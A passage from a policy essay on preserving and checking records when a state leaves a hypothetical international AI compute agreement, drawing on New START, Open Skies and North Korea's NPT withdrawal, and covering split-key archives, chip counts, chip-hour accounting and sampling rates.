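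The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight. START I required the testing side to supply the original tapes or copies, on reels that fitted the playback equipment it provided, according to the US State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*. New START let the two countries agree on how much telemetry to exchange. In one round, each handed over data on a single launch from 2012, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported.

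New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information* has detailed rules to make the copies usable. With every recording, the sender had to supply a full description of the data format, including the position of each measurement and the order of the bits, and could not refer the other side to the description of an earlier launch. If a recording was incomplete or unreadable, the receiver could complain, and the sender had to explain the fault or send a replacement. Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment, offer it for sale with spare parts, and train up to 14 of the other side's staff.

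An AI agreement needs similar rules. A usage log in a company's private format may be meaningless without the company's software, and the company may no longer answer questions about it after the state leaves. While the state is still a member, the verification body should receive the format description and a working program for reading the logs, and should test both on real entries.

The two governments exchanged copies only of what they were willing to show, which did not include their most sensitive technology. The annex excluded telemetry from re-entry vehicles, the parts of missiles that carry the warheads, and let each side encrypt the broadcasts from launches it did not intend to share.

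### After the suspension and the expiry

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia promised to respect the treaty's central limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia halted its data exchanges, notifications and telemetry, and that the United States responded with countermeasures. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally, but the United States had not replied.

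Neither event affected the copies that each side already had. An American analyst who doubts a Russian declaration from 2015 can look it up without asking Moscow. There are no such copies for the last three years of the treaty, because the exchanges had stopped while the limits still applied. A state that planned to break an AI agreement could also stop sending copies first. If deliveries were daily, though, the other parties would notice within a day or two and could demand an explanation while the state was still a member.

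It is less clear whether the confidentiality rules still apply. Under START I, a government could not publish the telemetry it received unless the parties agreed, although it could show the data to officials who needed it for their treaty work, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*. Article VII of New START protected geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers of individual weapons in the same way. But neither Article VII nor Article XIV, which deals with the treaty's duration, extends this protection to the period after the treaty ends. The United States or Russia could now argue that a duty to do something in future ends with the treaty, and a state leaving an AI agreement might argue the same about its logs.

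The United States and China each have a practical reason to keep the other's records secret, since either could answer a leak with one of its own. That restraint depends on both sides having similar secrets to lose. A small country whose chip register is on file with both could not make a comparable threat, so it would need a written duty of confidentiality that continues after a state withdraws and after the agreement ends.

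### Encrypted copies and split keys

A neutral state could store encrypted copies of the records without being able to read them, but this protection depends on who has the key. If only the leaving state has it, that state can make the whole archive unreadable by deleting the key. If the neutral state also has it, the neutral state can read everything, and foreign spies will know where to find a readable copy.

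A split key avoids both outcomes. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret number into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can recover it while any two learn nothing. The method works because three points determine a parabola but two do not.

Suppose that the key is 42. The state picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses them to write the formula 42 + 3*x* + 2*x*². It gives each holder the value of the formula for a different *x*:

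| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 47 | 56 | 69 | 86 | 107 |

The key is the value at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can find it by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third: 141 − 168 + 69 = 42. Holders 1 and 2 alone have only two points, and a parabola through those points can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

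The number of shares needed to open the archive also determines how many holders can block access. If any *t* of *n* holders can recover the key, then any *n* − *t* + 1 can make it unrecoverable by destroying their shares. If three of five shares are needed, any three holders can open the archive or block access to it. Requiring only two would make blocking harder, since four holders would have to refuse, but any two could then read the records.

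Suppose that the United States, China, two neutral states and the verification body each hold a share, and any three shares give access to the records. If the United States leaves, it cannot block access by itself, and China cannot read the American records without two of the other holders. Smaller members are less well protected, because the United States and China together would need only one more share to read their records.

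Three holders could also meet in secret and read the archive without the leaving state finding out, whereas a broken seal is visible. Drafters can reduce this danger by giving the disks to a custodian that has no share of the key. They can also require a separate key for each facility and each day. A request about the five-day run would then unlock only five days of records from one data centre.

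The leaving state encrypts the archive itself, so it could fill the disks with random data or give out false shares. The verification body has to test for this before the state leaves. It could pick a few days at random, have the holders recover the keys for those days, and compare the decrypted records with the roots it received at the time. Inspectors could do this inside the data centre, so the records would not leave the building in readable form.

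### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can destroy the records | Who can read them | Is the leaving state's cooperation needed after exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaving state keeps everything | The leaving state, perhaps without anyone noticing for years | The leaving state | Yes, at every step |
| Joint seal on its territory | The leaving state, though the next inspection would reveal it | Both sides together; the leaving state alone if it breaks the seal | Yes, for inspections, new disks and opening the seal |
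| Encrypted copies with a neutral holder, key with the leaving state | The leaving state, by deleting the key and its own copy | The leaving state | Yes, for the key |
| Copies to every party | No single state | Every party | No |
| Encrypted archive abroad, key split three out of five | Any three holders, by destroying their shares, or the custodian if it has the only copy | Any three holders with access to the disks | No, if tests before exit showed that the archive was genuine |

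No arrangement is best in every respect. If the remaining parties can examine a record without the leaving state's help, they can also read it against that state's wishes. A government will accept this for some records and refuse it for others, so a treaty needs different arrangements for the chip register, the usage logs and the training transcripts.

### What a leaving state knows about the others

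A state that leaves also takes with it what it has learned about the remaining members. This problem arose under the Treaty on Open Skies, which allows members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty had 34 members when the United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave. Under Article IX, any member can obtain the images from any flight but may use them only for the treaty's purposes.

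Russia feared that the United States would keep receiving pictures of Russian territory from NATO allies still in the Open Skies Treaty. *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in October that these allies would face "a conflict of obligations". Russia had asked them to confirm their commitments in diplomatic notes, and the response disappointed Ryabkov.

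Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how the dispute then escalated quickly. On 12 November, ten days before the American exit took effect, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written legal guarantees that the remaining members would not pass data on flights over Russia to the United States or close the airspace over American bases in their countries. In December Russia submitted a draft decision on data security to the treaty's commission, which was due to discuss it in January. Before that meeting, Russia demanded that the others accept the draft in legally binding form by 1 January 2021. Sixteen European members refused, though they remained willing to talk. Russia announced on 15 January that it would withdraw, and its exit took effect that December.

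The other members had reasons to refuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) argues that written assurances would have added nothing to the existing treaty, and that Washington would have learned little from the pictures that it didn't already know from its satellites. It attributes Russia's campaign more to a wish for equal status with the United States than to security concerns. Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021) takes the fear about data more seriously and counts it, along with political motives, among the causes of Russia's exit.

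The same fear would be more justified in an AI agreement. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't read the serial numbers of its chips or see what the chips are doing. If the United States left and Japan and Britain stayed, China would have good reason to ask whether its chip register would still reach Washington. Under the MIRI draft, Washington would already have every register up to the day it left.

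A state that leaves will still know what it has read, and it is almost impossible to check whether it has deleted its files. A treaty can limit the damage by giving each member less data to begin with. The United States and China could examine other members' registers at the verification body's offices instead of taking copies home. They would probably object, since the MIRI draft gives them the data so that they need not rely on anyone else's analysis. A compromise would be to stop sending a state new data about other members once it gives notice of withdrawal. Otherwise it could collect another year of registers before leaving.

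The treaty should also forbid members from passing protected data to states outside the agreement, including former members. The confidentiality paragraph in the model clause binds only the verification body, so governments need a separate rule. The Open Skies members could not agree on such a rule in the few months around the American exit, when Russia's demand for one looked like an accusation. This rule would be easier to negotiate before anyone knows which state will leave first.

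### What a major power would send abroad

The most serious objection to keeping the records abroad is that almost certainly no major power would let its model weights or training data leave the country. The MIRI draft does not even let inspectors take data out of a facility, and Scher and colleagues list among the risks of their own proposal that verification could leak sensitive information. Encryption would not reassure a security service for long, because a rival that copied the archive could keep it for decades and wait for a flaw in the cipher or for one of the keyholders to change sides.

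The usual reply is that a state can keep the weights and data at home and send the commitments and the chip register abroad. The commitments and the register take up little storage, and the commitments reveal nothing about the records. The register is no more sensitive than the nuclear missile locations that the United States and Russia shared with each other. The two rivals kept up that exchange for about twelve years under New START alone, which makes the reply credible.

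But the reply covers only altered records, not deleted ones. If the state in the engineer's story wiped its disks after leaving, the register would still show that 10,000 chips were at the site in March, but the log entries about them would be gone.

A third kind of record, held abroad, could fill part of this gap. The commitments already require an entry for every chip every hour. If each entry contained only the chip's number, the type of work and short fingerprints of the model before and after, it might take 100 bytes. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then produce about 240 megabytes a day, and ten years of entries would come to less than a terabyte, which fits on a single disk.

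These hourly entries contain no weights, code or customer text, but they show how busy each data centre was and when. A military would want to hide that, so the entries are a good candidate for an encrypted archive with a split key. If the engineer produced a document naming the model in training that March, investigators could compare it with 1.2 million entries that the state could no longer delete. If the operator had falsely recorded the run as customer service, the archived entries would be false too. The archive alone would not prove that a training run took place, because the checkpoints and the traffic data would still be in the leaving state.

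The transcripts and the sampled customer text are too sensitive to send abroad in any form. They should stay at home in two sealed sets, even though the state could then destroy them. The annex on records could divide the material as follows:

> The Verification Body shall keep the chip registers and all commitments in at least two States. Each day, every declared facility shall send a custodian outside the Party's territory an encrypted file with an hourly entry for each registered chip. Five holders approved by the Party and the Verification Body shall each have a share of the key to that file, and the custodian shall have none. Any three holders together may open the file if a request under the duty to produce covers its facility and date. The Party shall keep training transcripts and sampled customer text on its own territory, in two places, under joint seal. No Party shall publish protected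 information that it received about another Party under this Agreement, or pass it to a State outside the Agreement. This duty continues after a Party withdraws and after this Agreement ends. The Verification Body shall stop sending a Party such information when that Party gives notice of withdrawal.

Some governments may refuse to send even encrypted hourly entries for their military data centres. Negotiators could let them deposit only cryptographic commitments for those sites. A government that did this would take on more risk, because if a fire or a hasty official destroyed its disks, it would have no copy abroad to support its account.

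## Securing the records between notice and exit

When a state gives notice, its training transcripts and sampled customer text are still on its own territory, even if it has been sending encrypted hourly entries abroad. It remains a member until its exit takes effect, and inspectors can still enter its data centres. The notice period is their last chance to establish which records exist and seal them. But inspectors can lose the evidence even while they are in the country, as the IAEA did in North Korea in 1994.

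### The reactor fuel at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, according to public accounts cited in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the waste. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

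Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the liquid waste. If the declaration was true, the samples should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. They did not match each other or that history, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and might have more plutonium than it had declared, though it could not tell whether the extra amount was grams or kilograms. In a paper for the NPT Review Conference (1995), North Korea suggested that the agency had miscalculated. It also said its scientists had poured the leftovers of a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

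The IAEA asked for operating records and for access to two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise the sites. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The agency replied that its safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three-month notice period. North Korea turned inspectors away in March, and in May it restricted what they could do. On 11 June, one day before the exit would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal.

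The best remaining evidence was the fuel inside the reactor. The longer a rod stays in a running reactor, the more its composition changes. North Korea said the rods were the reactor's first set, in place since 1986. If it had secretly replaced the first set during a long shutdown in 1989, the rods now in the reactor would show about three years' less use. The change also depends on a rod's position in the reactor, so inspectors needed to take selected rods from known positions, keep them apart under seal and measure them later. The agency had explained this to North Korea in February 1993.

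On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the agency that it had already started unloading the reactor without these measures. Inspectors came and asked it to wait, but it refused. By late May almost half the fuel was out, according to a report by the agency's head, Hans Blix, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994). The UN Security Council urged North Korea to unload the rest in a way that would allow later measurement, and the agency offered three ways to do so. Workers instead dumped some 8,000 rods haphazardly into baskets, according to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*. In early June the agency reported that the opportunity had gone and that the situation was "irreversible", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). In a letter that Pak (1994) circulated at the UN, North Korea called this a "hasty conclusion".

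That October, in the Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its nuclear programme in return for two new reactors and fuel oil. The IAEA's questions about the past had to wait until much of the construction was complete. GAO found that neither the deal nor the agreements that followed mentioned preserving information in the meantime, although American officials considered the duty "implicit". North Korea called the agency's requests premature. Seventeen rounds of technical talks, which at first focused on preserving information, brought no progress on the key issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Meanwhile, some of the isotopes inspectors wanted to measure were decaying. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the NPT the next month.

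Outsiders still don't know whether North Korea replaced the fuel in 1989, but the waste tank may help answer that. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated samples of the mixed waste from both possible histories, and their analysis identified the correct one each time. The estimates of total plutonium production differed only slightly, at 79 and 83 kilograms. Nobody has been able to try this on the real waste.

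### Hardware as evidence

The missing record at Yongbyon was physical, a set of metal rods in a known arrangement, and data centres contain similar physical evidence. A disk counts the hours it has run, so one with three months of use can't hold the original of a five-year-old log. Deleted files often remain recoverable until something overwrites them. NVIDIA's data-centre chips store a lifetime tally of memory errors, which could show that a supposedly unused spare has been used. The cabling shows whether thousands of chips could have trained one model together or could only have worked in small groups to serve customers. This evidence can contradict a false log, but it doesn't show what the chips computed.

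Removing chips under *Article XV* of the MIRI draft would put this evidence at risk. Unplugging a cluster destroys the evidence in its wiring, and unlabelled disks, like mixed fuel rods, are of little use because inspectors can't easily tell where each one came from. The remaining parties want the chips removed and might even press the crew to work faster.

Inspectors should therefore photograph the cabling, read the counters and label each disk with its server and rack before anyone moves the equipment. The verification body can encourage cooperation by refusing to certify the removal of any cluster it has not recorded. Otherwise the state might ignore its instructions, as happened to the IAEA even though it had explained the right method a year in advance.

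### Seven steps

1. On the day of notice, every operator switches off automatic deletion and stops reusing old disks. Andersen's staff went on shredding until a subpoena arrived, so the notice itself should trigger the freeze.

2. Within two weeks, the state makes a final commitment to every archive, including backups. A device that both sides trust reads each stored record and compares its hash with the roots from earlier years. A missing record leaves a hash that nothing matches. A 28 TB disk takes about 31 hours to read at 250 megabytes a second, but the operator can read many disks at once.

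3. Inspectors check the chip register by physical count. If a team needs ten minutes to open a server with eight H100s and read the serial numbers, it needs about 26 working days for 10,000 chips. Thirty teams could count a million chips in about four months. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips at first, so opening the servers would not be a new intrusion.

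4. The two sides copy or seal the priority records. Usage logs, the random numbers behind the commitments and the keys to encrypted archives come first, because they take up little space and much of the rest is useless without them. Next come the transcripts of runs that needed approval, then the paperwork behind the register.

5. Inspectors test the copies on a machine that the operator did not supply. They decrypt files, recompute the hashes and open the records with the stored software.

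6. Inspectors interview the people who kept the records. They ask which systems produced no logs, who could edit entries, what the abbreviations mean and where old backups went. When the United States and others tried to check North Korea's past production in 2008, the agreed measures included interviews with technical staff as well as site visits and documents, according to NCNK (2008). North Korea had already handed over 18,000 pages about Yongbyon, a US official says in a briefing published by the Acronym Institute. With an archive of that size, a former shift manager could save investigators months.

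7. Both sides sign a closing statement that lists the records, their locations and every known gap, with its dates and the state's explanation. If the state won't sign, the verification body records the refusal and issues the statement alone. On the last day, each facility sends one more root to cover the records made since the final commitment.

### Twelve months or three

The steps overlap, and each site can ship its chips once inspectors have finished recording and counting them.

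| Step | With 12 months | With three months | What the shorter period leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend deletion | Day 1 | Day 1 | Nothing |
| Final commitment | Days 2–14 | Days 2–14 | Nothing |
| Record cabling, counters and disk positions | Months 1–4 | Weeks 2–5 | Smaller sites |
| Count chips | Months 1–5 | Weeks 2–6 | The full count; inspectors open 300 random servers at each large site |
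| Copy or seal | Months 2–7 | Weeks 3–9 | The register's paperwork and the second set of sampled text |
| Interviews | Months 3–10 | Weeks 4–11 | Everyone except the chief record-keeper at each large site |
| Test copies | Months 7–9 | Weeks 9–11 | Most archives; inspectors test a random selection |
| Settle disputes and sign | Months 10–12 | Weeks 12–13 | Most of the time for disputes |

Sampling works fairly well for the chip count. If one server in a hundred has a false entry, a random sample of 300 servers has at least a 95% chance of including one. But sampling can't detect chips in a building that the state never declared, and inspectors are less likely to hear of such a building when they have fewer interviews and less paperwork.

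Disputes are a bigger problem. Under the model clause, a state has 30 days to produce a record, and naming the arbitrators can take another 30. One refusal could therefore use up two-thirds of a three-month notice period before the tribunal met. A treaty can discourage stalling by pausing the notice period while the state refuses access.

The NPT has no agreed procedure for the three months between a state's notice and its withdrawal. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, proposed one in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Members would consult at once and ask the IAEA's board to meet quickly about a final inventory of the items under safeguards. The last three review conferences, the latest in May, failed to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control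 Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). Drafters of an AI agreement should settle the procedure in the treaty itself.

### The freeze and privacy law

A freeze on deletion conflicts with privacy law, which generally requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need. It also conflicts with the security practice of deleting data so that it cannot be stolen.

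A domestic law requiring companies to keep records can resolve part of the conflict. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but makes an exception where the law requires a company to keep it. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on communications for six months to two years, partly because it covered the whole population without distinction. A requirement to keep all customer text for a year could fail for the same reason.

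At least one AI company has already operated under a freeze on deletion. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The freeze did not cover business customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

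A treaty could similarly make the freeze complete for the first two weeks and then allow a few exemptions:

- Operators may again delete customer text outside the agreed sample, at the cost that nobody can later check the minutes between samples.
- If a person asks a company to erase data that the treaty protects, the company moves the data to the sealed archive, where its staff can't use it. The person has to accept that a copy survives.
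- A security team may wipe an infected machine after copying its disk. The copy preserves the malware too, so it has to stay offline.
- Staff may replace passwords and keys, but any old key that opens an archive goes under seal. A thief who obtained it could read that archive.

Every exemption also gives the state a way to disguise an improper deletion. An operator could label an incriminating file as infected, or as unsampled customer text. Operators should therefore log each deletion and keep the file for a few days so that inspectors can check a random sample. If 100 of 10,000 deletions are dishonest, checking 200 gives an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one is dishonest, the chance is 2%. Because the state may need to delete only one file, the most important records should have no exemption.

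The annex on records could provide:

> *Preservation on notice.* From the day a Party gives notice of withdrawal, its operators shall stop deleting records. They shall not move, dismantle or disable covered hardware until the Verification Body has recorded it. Within 14 days the Party shall commit to the contents of every archive. After that, operators may delete unsampled customer text, and may wipe an infected device once they have copied it. They shall log every deletion and let the Verification Body inspect each file before they delete it. These exemptions do not cover checkpoints, usage logs or the random numbers used in commitments. Days on which the Party refuses access do not count towards the notice period. If the Party suspends or revokes its notice, that notice lapses.

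### Three moments of loss

A state can lose or destroy records before notice, between notice and exit, or after exit. After exit it controls everything on its territory, and the main protection is the records other states hold abroad. The closing statement lists the files that existed on the last day, so if the state later can't produce one of them, it was lost or destroyed after exit. The loss may go unnoticed until someone asks for the file, perhaps years later.

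Losses during the notice period are easier to date. If a file is in the final commitment on day 14 and missing when inspectors test the archive in month eight, it disappeared in between, while the freeze applied. Inspectors are still in the country, so they can look for a backup or question the staff. They may not be able to stop a determined government from destroying records, but they will know roughly what it destroyed and when.

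The period before notice is the hardest to protect because only the state knows it plans to leave. A government could shorten its retention settings, recycle old disks or move to new software that loses the old logs, and any of these would look like ordinary maintenance. The final commitment would reveal the missing records within two weeks of notice but could not restore them.

Protections therefore have to run throughout membership. Frequent deposits of roots and the daily encrypted file abroad provide some of this protection. The verification body should also regularly request randomly chosen old records. Suppose a data centre has five years of log entries and the state secretly erases the five days of the banned run. If the body requests 20 random entries a month, it has a 48% chance of finding the gap within a year. With 100 a month, the chance rises to 96%. A state that erases the entries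 a week before giving notice would probably escape these tests. Only the copy abroad would then still show what it had logged for those days.

Some governments give warning that they may leave. A member of Iran's parliament has introduced a bill to leave the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. The verification body could ask for more records when a party openly debates leaving, but the government would probably take this as an accusation. The body would do better to test every member often enough that it doesn't need to ask for more.

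### Leaving without notice or during a war

North Korea gave almost no notice when it left the NPT in 2003. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) explain that it revived its 1993 notice and argued that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Under the annex paragraph above, that notice would have lapsed in 1993.

A state can also ignore the rule and shut the inspectors out. The verification body would notice quickly, because the next roots would not arrive. It would still have all earlier roots, the hourly entries up to the previous day and a chip register at most 90 days old. The other governments could order companies on their own territory to keep relevant files, such as a chipmaker's sales records or a foreign customer's copies of its traffic. Inside the leaving state, domestic law should start the freeze automatically when the deposits stop, so that data centre managers do not have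 to wait for an order the government will not give. The remaining parties should also treat the state as a member until the full notice period has passed. The 2015 working paper similarly held that no declaration could shorten the NPT's three-month notice period.

A state could well leave an agreement during a war. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran deciding whether to stay in the NPT while the United States wages war on it. In March 1993 North Korea put off an inspection, citing a "state of semi war" it had declared over a joint American and South Korean military exercise. The IAEA answered that this could not impede safeguards. That answer was reasonable during an exercise, but inspectors can't count chips in a city that is being bombed.

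The attackers may also destroy the evidence, especially if AI hardware is their target. Even a strike that misses the archive would let the state blame the attack for files it had wiped itself. One of the two sealed sets should therefore be kept far from any data centre from the start. The checkpoints of a lawful run fit on so few disks that a neutral embassy could store them if both sides agreed. The count and the interviews would have to wait until the fighting stopped.

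The operator can make the final commitment before inspectors arrive, as long as it can still read its disks. Without a jointly trusted device, the commitment would be weaker evidence that the archives were complete, but any later change to them would still be detectable. A root is usually written as 64 characters, so an official could read it to the verification body over the telephone.

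## Checking past compliance from the kept records

Suppose the state in the engineer's story, perhaps under a new government, agrees to produce its records. The verification body now has the chip register, several years of log entries, a set of training transcripts and the roots the state deposited while it was a member. It can't examine all of this in detail. It should start with quick checks that need little help from the state, and leave the slower ones until it knows where to look.

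| Step | What investigators need | Can they do it without the leaving state? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the chip register against production and sales data | The register; chipmakers' and exporters' records | Yes for imported chips, no for chips the state makes itself |
| 2. Add up chip-hours | The hourly log entries | Yes, if the keyholders open the archive abroad |
| 3. Check the records against earlier commitments | The roots and the records | Not for records stored at home |
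| 4. Draw a random sample | A random number that neither side chose | Yes |
| 5. Replay the sample | Transcripts, the original software, suitable chips | No |
| 6. Follow up the gaps | Former staff, foreign companies, intelligence | Partly |

### Counting the chips

Every later step depends on the register, so investigators should first compare it with records that the state doesn't control. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert building may be hard to find. They also expect a state that breaks a ban to hide the training run, perhaps by spreading it over several sites of about 5,000 chips each, so the chip count has to include small sites.

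The comparison checks whether the records account for every chip the state bought. Suppose foreign exporters sold the state 21,000 H100s, the register lists 20,000, and scrapping certificates account for another 600. That leaves 400 chips unaccounted for, less than 2% of the purchases. At 40% utilisation, 400 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 72 days, so investigators can't dismiss the difference as a clerical error.

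Chips the state makes itself are harder to count, because no foreign seller has a record of them. Investigators would need the factory's own figures for how many silicon wafers it processed and what share of the chips worked. About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on one wafer. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers and reports that 50% of the chips worked when 60% did, it can hide 6,000 chips. The United States and China both have chip factories, so the annex on records should cover production records as well as registers.

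### The chip-hour account

Once investigators know how many chips there were, they can start the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose. In a year of 8,760 hours, 20,000 H100-equivalents supply 175.2 million chip-hours. If logged work and proven idle time account for 168.2 million of them, 7 million, or 4%, remain unexplained.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Seven million chip-hours would be enough for about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling. To rule out even one run of 10^24 FLOP, investigators would have to explain 99.6% of the year's chip-hours, all but about 694,000. At the faster rate used in the draft, they would have to explain 99.84%.

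No published auditing method is guaranteed to do this. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic disclosure method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create. They expect a 6% error from stronger auditing, which would still leave 10.5 million chip-hours unexplained here, enough for fifteen runs at the ceiling. They also write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal.

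Shorter accounting periods don't stop a developer from hiding a banned run. With a 6% error, the unexplained time on 20,000 chips is too little for one banned run only if each period is shorter than about 24 days. But a developer can save a checkpoint at the end of one period and resume training in the next, so a run could be spread across the unexplained time of several periods.

The pattern of the missing hours is more informative than their total. Seven million missing chip-hours could mean that each of the 20,000 chips lacks log entries for about an hour a day, at scattered times. Restarts and lost log files could explain that, and a large training run could hardly use those hours because its chips have to work together. The same total could mean that 10,000 chips disappear from the logs together for 29 days. Investigators should therefore look for gaps, even short ones, that occur at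 the same time on many chips. If all 20,000 chips are missing from the logs for the same hour every night, they could complete a banned run in 35 nights.

### Proving that chips were idle

A log entry that reads "idle" is only the operator's claim, so idle time counts as explained only if someone can prove the hardware was idle. Electricity measurements would be better evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. A statistical model was fitted to the current drawn during permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, a continuous monitor detected all 188 episodes,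 typically within three seconds.

This is a better result than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be difficult to classify work by its power use if a state was trying to cheat. But the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Investigators would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips setting off alarms together for days, as they would during a large run.

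The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator leaves idle time out of the recording, the monitor raises an alarm almost whenever the chips are idle, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss it later without any sign of a fault. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording while the state is still a member, and the annex should require the state to keep the measurements.

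### What a balanced account leaves open

The logged chip-hours can match the total available even if the log is false. The engineer's five-day run used 1.2 million chip-hours on 10,000 chips, but the operator logged them as customer service, so they leave no gap in the account. Adding up hours also can't reveal work on chips missing from the register.

The totals also don't show which jobs belonged together. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use "compute structuring" to mean splitting or altering jobs to stay outside a rule. Ten lawful jobs can use the same number of hours as one banned run split into ten pieces, and only the model's hashes distinguish the two cases.

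Some chip time will always remain unexplained, and the parties have to decide how much they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no technical expert had calculated either. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement could set its tolerance in advance, for example at the chip-hours needed for one training run at the ceiling. If the parties wait until a state has left, they will probably base the figure on what they already think of that state.

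### Matching records to commitments

Investigators next hash the records they received and compare the results with the Merkle roots deposited during membership. They should begin with the dates around any gap and the roots marked as late.

Investigators should also check that the segments of a training transcript belong to one continuous run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under their SciCheck protocol, as described, a developer could commit segments of one training run and then hand over the model from another. An investigator can detect this by checking that the hashes link each segment to the next and that the last segment belongs to the finished model. *OVIG* includes such a chain of hashes, bound to both the declared starting model and the finished one. Checking the chain takes little compute because it needs only the hashes.

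These matches show that the files are old and belong together, but not that the declared training produced them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that recompiling a program from its source code can often produce an identical file, so comparing hashes can test how the program was made. Trained models can't be reproduced bit for bit, so a matching hash doesn't show how a checkpoint was trained. To check the declared training, investigators have to repeat some of it.

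### How many records to check

They can't repeat all of it, so they test a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* checks all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of checking 3,200 records when 0.1% of all the records are false. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Because the total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, a sample of 3,200 works as well for a billion records as for a million, provided that the same share is false.

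| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In the example with 20,000 chips, the five-day run accounts for 0.68% of a year's hourly entries, so 436 random checks give a 95% chance of finding it. If investigators have to search ten years of entries, they need nearly 4,400. If they have the engineer's dates, they can check only those five days. Half of the entries for those days are false, so five random checks give a 97% chance of finding one.

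Jin and colleagues show the same benefit in training records. In one of their examples, a dishonest provider slips bad data into 10% of the training set. Checking 20% of all the records at random has only a 36% chance of detecting this, while checking 10% of the records that cover data entering the model has a 98% chance.

The formula assumes that investigators recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many checks. The formula also assumes that the operator couldn't predict the sample. In SciCheck, a developer who sees the random draws during training can wait for the last one and then fabricate the rest of the run. Jin and colleagues similarly prefer to start checking only after training is over and all commitments have been submitted. Checks made after a state's exit meet this condition because the state can no longer change its commitments.

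The formula covers only records that the state committed to. Cankaya and colleagues' method does not cover undeclared computers, so even a million checks would not find a hidden data centre.

### Repeating a stretch of training

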